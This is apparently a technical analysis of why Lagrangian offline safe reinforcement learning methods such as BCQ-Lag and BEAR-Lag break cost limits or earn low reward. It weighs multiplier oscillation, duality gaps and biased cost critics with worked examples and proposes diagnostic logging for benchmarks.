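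In the example with the gradually changing policy, if λ follows only the integral term, with K_I = 0.003, p swings in a cycle of about 360 updates and never settles. Adding OSRL's proportional term makes each swing only about 15% as large as the one before. The amount of damping depends on how quickly the policy responds to λ, which differs between tasks, but OSRL uses the same three gains for all of them. No choice of gains would help the policy that always jumps to the best p, because its p is always 0 or 1.

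### Where the controller's cost estimate comes from

FSRL's controller uses the recorded cost of training episodes. In BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, as Xu and colleagues formulate them, the controller uses the cost critic's average prediction, so the excess cost e is that prediction minus the limit, and the controller can only be as accurate as the critic.

Damping the controller can't correct a biased cost estimate. λ settles where the *estimated* cost equals the limit, whatever the gains, so a critic that always underestimates the cost by 5 leaves the true cost 5 over the limit. λ can still converge smoothly in this case, so its curve doesn't show the violation.

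Bias and oscillation can also reinforce each other. When λ swings, the policy moves between risky and cautious behaviour, which changes the actions the critic has to evaluate. Some of these actions may be out-of-distribution, where the critic's estimates are least reliable. The controller then responds to the new errors as if they were real changes in cost.

### Evidence from offline training

The most direct evidence of oscillation in offline training comes from the 2021 experiments by Xu and colleagues, who describe BCQ-Lag's learning curves as "zig-zag" and report that BEAR-Lag's two multipliers rose alternately. Their baselines used the plain multiplier update, which has only the integral term, so they lacked the damping used in OSRL.

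Their curves show reward and cost, not λ, and each point averages only ten test episodes, so some of the zigzags could be test noise. The points are also 5,000 training steps apart, so a cycle of a few hundred steps would appear as irregular jumps. The curves are consistent with an oscillating multiplier, but they don't establish that λ caused the zigzags or show how long a cycle lasted.

The DSRL results do not show whether the multiplier λ oscillated, because Liu and colleagues report only the scores of final policies and print no curves for λ. Published curves of λ from offline training seem to be rare. Chemingui and colleagues write that Lagrangian methods for offline problems tend to oscillate, diverge or learn policies with almost no reward, and they attribute this to the coupling between the two optimisation problems. They make this claim when introducing their own method, and they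 support it by citing earlier work rather than by measuring λ.

The DSRL scores provide some indirect evidence. If the cost estimates were accurate and λ merely oscillated, the policy's cost would average about the limit over a long run. Some final policies would be above the limit and others below, and with enough tasks and seeds the average normalised cost would be close to 1. In the ten-step example, it is 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.7 × 0 = 1. BCQ-Lag's average was between 2 and 3.3 in every suite, and BEAR-Lag's was 0.39 on the driving tasks. Oscillation around an accurate estimate is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of either result, although it could have added to the violations on particular tasks.

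A slow controller is not a convincing explanation for the high costs either. Suppose OSRL updates λ as FSRL does, once per training update. Over the 100,000 updates of a robot task, an average estimated excess of only 0.1 would bring the integral term to

0.003 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 30

One unit of predicted cost would then cancel 30 units of predicted reward. So two explanations are likely when BCQ-Lag's final cost was several times the limit. The critic's estimates may have averaged near or below the limit for most of training, which means they were far too low. Or λ may have been very high without making the policy safe, which is plausible because λ doesn't affect the actions that BCQ-Lag's generative model proposes.

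Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording λ and the critic's estimate during training, and by testing the policy in the simulator at regular intervals. They would not need to use the tests for training. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause:

| λ | Critic's estimate of cost | Measured cost | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings up and down | Swings around the limit | Swings around the limit | Oscillation |
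| Stays near zero | Below the limit | Above the limit | Underestimated cost |
| Keeps rising | Above the limit | Above the limit | Policy does not respond to the penalty |
| Keeps rising | Above the limit | Far below the limit | Overestimated cost |

### Steadier multipliers in 2026

Researchers continued to work on the oscillation in 2026, but mainly for online training, where the agent can observe the true cost of its current behaviour.

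Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID controllers are too sensitive to their gains and that settings that work on one task often fail on another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering technique that treats everything that disturbs the cost, including noise and policy changes, as a single unknown quantity. ADRC estimates this quantity continuously and adjusts λ to cancel it.

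Their method also tightens the limit gradually. At the start of training the cost is usually far above the limit, and forcing it down at once can make λ overshoot. The controller therefore follows a moving target r that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit κ smoothly. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is

r(t) = κ + (starting cost − κ) × (1 + ct) × e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a limit of 25 and a starting cost of 85, the target is about 69 at ct = 1, 49 at ct = 2 and 27 at ct = 5.

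Zhang and colleagues combine the parts into one formula, a PID controller that acts on the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a small term for the target's acceleration. Ordinary PID control is a special case. The practical differences are the moving target and a rule that links the three gains. The rule includes a minimum gain for the disturbance estimate, which should ensure stability, but calculating it requires bounds on how strongly the unknown disturbances can vary. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their disturbance estimate has a smaller error than integral control's and, under a further condition on the gain, a shorter lag. The proof doesn't compare their estimate with PID control's.

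The method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67% on OmniSafe's online benchmarks. Rewards reportedly remained competitive, which suggests that the lower cost was not due to over-conservatism.

Other researchers change the objective instead of the controller. An *augmented* Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the excess cost. In the one-decision example, with ρ as the strength of this penalty, the policy maximises

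p − λ(p − 0.3) − (ρ/2)(p − 0.3)²

The best choice is now p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/ρ, as long as this is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the unique best choice is p = 0.3, and a small change in λ produces a small change in p instead of a jump. Suppose ρ = 1 and each update changes λ by ρ times the excess. Starting from λ = 0, the best choice is p = 1, which raises λ to 0.7. The next is p = 0.6, which raises λ to 1, and from then on p = 0.3. The final policy is correct without averaging.

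*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Such a network can oscillate more than a single λ, because raising the multiplier in a dangerous state can also raise it in similar but safe states. The method, ALaM, calculates each multiplier's updated value, max(0, λ + ρ × excess), and then trains the network to output that value. In the paper's experiments, a version built on SAC was safer, earned higher returns and trained more steadily than the baselines. The paper also notes that PID control often fails to beat the plain multiplier update in practice, so OSRL's controller may help less than the damping calculation suggests.

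*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian to train a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The ordinary Lagrangian can have many peaks and valleys across the possible actions, and changes in λ reshape them during training. The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty that makes the function smoother near the cost limit. The paper's method, ALGD, had competitive returns and consistently fewer violations than earlier methods.

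Cheng and colleagues apply the squared penalty to the predicted cost of each action, whereas the one-decision example applies it to the policy's average cost. Penalizing each action can smooth the choice among continuous actions such as steering angles. It would not stop the jumps in the one-decision example, because the two actions would have fixed penalties, and averaging them would still make the objective a straight line in p.

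Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the instability to inaccurate cost estimates early in training, which can make λ fluctuate or drift. They expect the problem to be worse for methods that learn from old data, because the data no longer match the current policy. ALGD is such a method, but it keeps collecting new experience that can correct its estimates. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag have only the old data, so success with ALGD or the other online methods is weak evidence that a steadier multiplier would make these two offline methods safe.

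## Whether the failures show a duality gap

With a duality gap, even the best possible λ could fail to lead to the best safe policy. This would be a more basic problem than a multiplier that doesn't converge, which is a fault of the training run. Theory rules out such a gap for constrained reinforcement learning in general, but the proof assumes that the policy can be chosen from a wider set than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag can produce.

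### The zero-gap theorem

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero under three conditions:

- The reward and cost of a single step are bounded.
- At least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).
- The search covers every randomised policy, meaning every rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state.

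The result isn't obvious, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their costs. Suppose a robot makes two turns and hits a hazard, at a cost of 1, only if both are to the left. A policy that always turns left has a cost of 1, and one that never does has a cost of 0. A policy that turns left with probability 0.5 at each turn has an expected cost of 0.25, while the average of the other two policies' costs is 0.5.

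The proof gets round this by describing a policy through its occupation measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t)

Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of ρ, so averaging two occupation measures also averages their rewards and costs. The averaged measure always belongs to some policy. In the robot example, that policy turns left half the time at the first turn. If it has turned left once, it always turns left again, because of the two original policies, only the always-left one reaches that point. The averaged policy's cost is 0.5.

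The best safe reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. If it is 50 at a limit of 10 and 80 at a limit of 30, it is at least 65 at a limit of 20. A straight line can then touch the curve from above at the chosen limit, and the dual bound is exact when λ equals the slope of this line.

The DSRL scores suggest that Slater's condition holds on most tasks. If a method's raw cost were at or above the tightest limit in all three settings, its average normalised cost would be at least

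(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.58

On 25 of the 38 tasks, at least one method in Liu and colleagues' results has a lower average than this, so at least one trained policy was below even the tightest limit. O3SRL, the minimax method of October 2025, does the same on three more. The other ten tasks are all in SafetyGymnasium, and their averages don't settle the question.

The theorem concerns discounted totals over an infinite horizon, while the benchmark uses undiscounted totals over an episode. The same argument works for episodes of fixed length, provided that the policy's input includes the current step.

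### Policies that a network can represent

No practical network can represent every randomised policy. Paternain and colleagues call a set of network policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, the set contains a policy π_θ with

∫ |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)| da ≤ ε in every state s

This distance is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never choose the same actions. Let P* be the best safe reward of any policy and D_θ the dual value when only network policies are available. Then

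P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) × ε / (1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c are the largest reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With γ = 0.99 and the other three quantities equal to 1, the possible loss is 200ε, out of a total reward of at most 100. An ε of 0.005 keeps the loss to 1%, but an ε of 0.5 makes the bound useless.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that using a good network to represent the policy adds almost nothing to the duality gap. They also note that commonly used networks often aren't good enough, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. OSRL's policies are of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe the policies of BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ as normal distributions whose means come from a network and whose variances are separate learned parameters. Suppose the best safe policy passes an obstacle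 on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, so that its action distribution has two narrow peaks. A single normal distribution can match only one of them, so its distance from the best policy is about 1, which is far too large for the bound to be useful.

The two methods also choose actions with little randomness, because each executes the highest-rated of several candidate actions, as Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ to do. BEAR is further restricted by its limit on the distance from the data. Paternain and colleagues expect that their proof could be adapted to a comparable limit in an online method, but they don't adapt it. The theorem therefore neither rules out a duality gap in either method nor shows that there is one.

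In their own small experiment, an agent in a grid world has to reach a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe bridge, which is on the shorter route, with 99% probability. When the algorithm found the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When it made a single approximate policy update for each λ, the gap shrank more slowly. Giving the agent a coarser view of its position widened the gap, and with the coarsest view the agent could not learn a successful policy. Only the coarser view changed which policies were available, so the gap left by the approximate updates was a shortfall in training, not a duality gap in the strict sense.

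### One decision, three causes

The one-decision problem from the discussion of oscillation is simple enough to show the possible causes of the failures one at a time. The policy takes a risky action with probability p, its expected reward and cost are both p, and the cost limit is 0.3. If the policy can use any p from 0 to 1, the best safe reward is 0.3 and the duality gap is zero.

#### A restricted set of policies

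Suppose only p = 0 and p = 1 are allowed. The best safe reward drops to 0. The Lagrangian is 0.3λ for p = 0 and 1 − 0.7λ for p = 1, and the larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.3. The duality gap is therefore 0.3. More accurate cost estimates or longer training would not reduce it.

Choosing between the two policies at random before each episode closes the gap, as the coin toss did in the driving example. The mixtures of policies that Chemingui and colleagues allow also close it. Reward and cost are linear in the mixing probabilities, so with mixing the gap is zero for any set of policies that includes a strictly safe one.

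A restriction can also exclude every safe policy. If staying close to the data forces the policy to take the risky action at least 40% of the time, λ rises indefinitely and the cost settles at 1.33 times the limit. The problem is then infeasible, which is different from a duality gap because the set contains no safe policy to compare the result with.

#### A multiplier that has not converged

If every p is allowed again and the costs are accurate, but training stops when λ is 0.5, the best response is p = 1, so the final policy's cost is 3.3 times the limit. The dual bound at this λ is 0.65, more than twice the best safe reward, but further updates of λ would lower it to 0.3.

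A ceiling on λ can cause the same problem permanently. If the risky action had a reward of 2 instead of 1, λ would need to reach 2. A ceiling of 1 would keep the policy at the unsafe p = 1, because at λ = 1 that policy has a Lagrangian value of 1.3 and the safe policy, p = 0.3, has a value of 0.6. This contradicts Chemingui and colleagues, who justify a bounded range by arguing that a solution with a positive multiplier is still a solution when the multiplier is changed to 1. In their experiments, O3SRL broke the limit more often with a lower ceiling.

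Even the correct λ may not identify the right policy, because every p is equally good at λ = 1 in the original problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more natural example. An agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return. The optimal policy chooses between the two options with equal probability everywhere, so the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

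Suppose each step at the base is worth 1 and each step at a site is worth λ. If λ is below 1, the agent leaves a site as soon as it arrives. It then spends half its time at the base, so each site gets at most a quarter if the agent splits the rest evenly. If λ is above 1, the agent never leaves the first site it reaches. At λ = 1, all policies score the same. Giving the sites different weights makes the agent neglect one of them. The duality gap is zero, but no choice of weights makes the agent prefer the right policy to the others.

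Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy λ as an extra input and continuing to update λ while the agent acts. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run, with a reward close to the optimum. An offline method could in principle be deployed this way, with λ updated from real costs instead of a critic's predictions. It would still incur some excess cost before λ adjusted, and its policy would need to behave sensibly at each value of λ.

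#### Wrong cost estimates

Suppose next that the critic predicts a cost of 0.2 for the risky action, whose true cost is 1. Every policy then appears to be within the limit, so λ falls to zero and the policy moves to p = 1. Under the critic's estimates, the best safe reward and the dual value are both 1, so the estimated duality gap is zero even though the policy's true cost is 3.3 times the limit.

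A smaller error has a smaller effect. If the critic predicts a cost q between 0.3 and 1 for the risky action, the policy can settle at p = 0.3/q, where its true cost is 1/q times the limit. For example, a prediction of 0.5 leads to a true cost of twice the limit.

Overestimates can make the limit look impossible to meet. If the critic predicts 0.35 for the safe action and 1.35 for the risky one, both 0.35 too high, then no policy appears to satisfy the limit of 0.3, and λ grows without bound. Once λ passes 1, the policy stays at p = 0 and earns no reward, although it could have earned 0.3 within the true limit. Slater's condition fails in the estimated problem even though it holds in the real one.

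If the critic instead predicts 0.35 for the safe action and only 0.36 for the risky one, the penalty does not outweigh the reward until λ reaches 100. With a step size of 0.1, that requires nearly 17,000 updates, and the policy takes the risky action throughout. An overestimate can therefore also produce a violation if the critic barely distinguishes between the actions.

#### Different causes, identical scores

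A benchmark that reports only the final policy's reward and cost would show the same two results for all three causes:

| Cause | Final policy p = 0: reward 0, normalised cost 0 | Final policy p = 1: reward 1, normalised cost 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Only p = 0 or p = 1 is allowed | Best safe policy available | λ is below 1 when training stops |
| λ has not converged | λ is above 1 when training stops | λ is below 1 when training stops |
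| Cost estimates are wrong | Safe action's cost looks too high | Risky action's cost looks too low |

### Complementary slackness

When there is no duality gap, the best safe policy π and the best multiplier λ satisfy

C(π) ≤ κ  and  λ × (C(π) − κ) = 0

The equation is known as complementary slackness. No solution has a cost above the limit. Either the policy's cost equals the limit, or λ is zero and the limit has no influence on the policy.

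A normalised cost above 1, averaged over three limits, means that the method broke at least one of them. BCQ-Lag did so on 30 of the 38 tasks and BEAR-Lag on 24, so training failed to reach a solution for at least one limit on these tasks. This is true whether or not there is a duality gap, because a policy that breaks the limit can't be the best safe policy. A cost only slightly above the limit could be chance, but both methods exceeded twice the limit on about half of the tasks.

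Complementary slackness is also a test of results that look safe. On five of the nine driving tasks, BEAR-Lag's average normalised cost was below a third, so its cost was under all three limits. At a solution, λ would then be zero, and the policy would earn as much reward as any policy can, safe or not. BEAR-Lag's reward on these tasks was between −0.03 and 0.02, and other methods earned far more. So either λ was not zero, or the policy did not maximise reward even without a penalty.

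The same arithmetic gives a minimum size for some practical gaps. On AntVelocity, BC-Safe had a reward of 0.98 and an average cost of 0.29, so its cost was at most 0.87 times any single limit. BEAR-Lag's reward of −1.01 was therefore at least 1.99 below the best safe policy's. On six driving tasks, the same arithmetic shows that BC-Safe or CDT stayed within every limit, and BEAR-Lag's reward fell short by at least 0.06 to 0.36, depending on the task. The true shortfalls may be larger, because nobody knows the best safe reward on these tasks.

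Lost reward is a poor measure of the failures that break the limit, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one, as p = 1 does in the one-decision problem. Liu and colleagues report no multipliers, critic estimates or dual values, so their results can show that a practical gap exists but not how much each cause contributes to it.

### Which cause fits which failure

#### The case for a duality gap

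A duality gap could arise because both methods choose their actions almost deterministically, while the theorem relies on randomisation, but in long episodes the resulting loss is often small. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps and earns 1 per step, or 1.05 when it exceeds the speed limit, with a cost limit of 20. The best policy speeds for 20 steps and earns 1,001. A deterministic policy that can't tell the steps apart must speed always or never, so its best safe reward is 1,000. The duality gap is therefore 1 point, about 0.1% of the reward. The gap in the one-decision problem is large only because a single risky choice uses more than three times the cost limit.

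The networks could also represent good policies. Liu and colleagues used the same size of policy network for every method except CDT, and BC-Safe earned 0.98 safely on AntVelocity with such a network. BEAR-Lag's distance limit can hardly have kept its policy close to the data, because that policy earned less than any recorded trajectory. The limit is therefore unlikely to have stopped BEAR-Lag from copying only the safe trajectories, even though doing so means moving away from the data as a whole.

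Differences between experiments are further evidence against a duality gap as the main cause. A duality gap depends on the problem and the available policies, so repeating the training should not change it. Yet on three velocity tasks, BEAR-Lag went from running too fast to barely moving when Kim and colleagues retrained it. Their code may have allowed a slightly different set of policies, but such a large change suggests a problem with training or estimation.

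A duality gap alone also would not explain why BCQ-Lag's average cost was so far above the limit. With accurate cost estimates, a restricted set of policies can make λ oscillate, but the average cost stays near the limit if the set includes a strictly safe policy and each policy update finds the best response to λ.

#### BCQ-Lag's violations

The most plausible explanations for BCQ-Lag's failures are that it underestimated the cost and that none of the policies it could learn were safe. Its costs were close to those of plain imitation and varied with the share of safe data, which supports the second explanation. If most of the actions its generative model proposes are unsafe, there may be no value of λ that makes the policy safe.

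The strength of this explanation depends on the number of candidates. If a tenth of the proposals are safe, the chance that none of the candidates is safe is 35% with 10 candidates but below 0.003% with 100. A method that drew 100 candidates would almost always have a safe one available if it considered cost when choosing, but it could still choose an unsafe one every time if it used predicted reward alone.

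Underestimated cost explains the worst case better. On HalfCheetahVelocity, BCQ-Lag's cost was higher than that of any recorded trajectory, so closeness to the data can't have forced it that high. But underestimation can explain the averages only if the estimates are badly wrong. By the formula for the one-decision problem, the critic must predict only a third of the true cost for the cost to reach three times the limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides some experimental support from online training. Its method, like DRCORL, adds a margin for disagreement among several cost critics, which corrects the underestimation and improves compliance with the limit. According to the paper, this correction can also reduce reward because it makes some safe policies appear unsafe.

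COptiDICE learned almost the same policy at every limit tested, so its multiplier λ had no effect. Either λ stayed at zero because the estimated cost was always below the limit, or the penalty was large but could not change the policy. We can't tell which from the scores, because they would be the same in both cases.

#### BEAR-Lag's low rewards

The main candidate explanations for the failures on the driving tasks are overestimated cost and a base method that never learned to drive. The overestimate would have to make every policy look unsafe, as in the earlier example, so that λ grows until reward hardly matters. It is less likely that the multiplier had too little time to adjust, because the longer training in the retest by Kim and colleagues barely changed the driving results. Their result doesn't rule out an overestimate, since more updates would not help if λ were growing without bound.

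If BEAR could not learn to drive even without a cost limit, the problem would be in the policy update itself. Paternain and colleagues assume in their convergence proof that this update always comes within some amount δ of the best policy for the current λ, and δ appears in the final error. If BEAR failed in this way, δ would be large regardless of λ. The retest's low rewards on the velocity tasks are clearer evidence of an excessive penalty.

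Together, the results suggest that estimation error is the main cause of the large violations, though infeasibility is a serious alternative explanation for BCQ-Lag. They do not establish what causes the driving failures, and they give little reason to attribute either problem to a duality gap.

### What a benchmark would need to record

Deciding between the causes would take the following records for every task, limit and seed:

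1. The multiplier λ, the estimated cost and the measured cost during training, which would also reveal oscillation. OmniSafe already logs λ as a standard metric in its online version of SAC with a multiplier. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the true cost over 100 test episodes and discounts it in the same way as the critic, so that the two numbers are comparable.
2. The critic's average prediction for the states where episodes start, as well as for the states in the dataset. A difference between the starting-state prediction and the measured cost is an error in the critic. A difference between the two predictions shows how much it matters that the algorithm averages over the dataset's states.
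3. Saved policies from the whole of training. If a random choice among them meets the limit and earns a good reward while the last policy does not, the multiplier's failure to settle is the likely cause.
4. Results from training at a range of fixed multipliers, including zero, like those that Chemingui and colleagues reported for DroneCircle.

A further experiment would update λ from the simulator's measured cost and change nothing else. If the violations disappeared, the cause would be the cost estimate normally used in the update. If λ rose and the policy remained unsafe, the cause would be how the policy responds to the penalty, either because the critic ranks actions incorrectly or because the policy is restricted to actions like those in the data. This would no longer be offline training, but it would be useful for diagnosis.

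Measuring the duality gap itself is harder. The dual value depends on the best policy for each λ, and a trained policy gives only a lower bound on how well the best one performs. The best safe policy found so far likewise gives only a lower bound on the best safe reward, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't bound the gap. Researchers could avoid this difficulty by running BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on data from problems small enough to solve exactly, like the grid world of Paternain and colleagues.

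Some of the other checks may not need new training runs. The OSRL page links to pretrained models for all the datasets, and the code saves training logs by default. If a saved model includes its cost critic, anyone with the simulator could compare the critic's prediction with the policy's actual cost. At 100 episodes per model, testing one BCQ-Lag model and one BEAR-Lag model on each of the 38 tasks would take 7,600 episodes.
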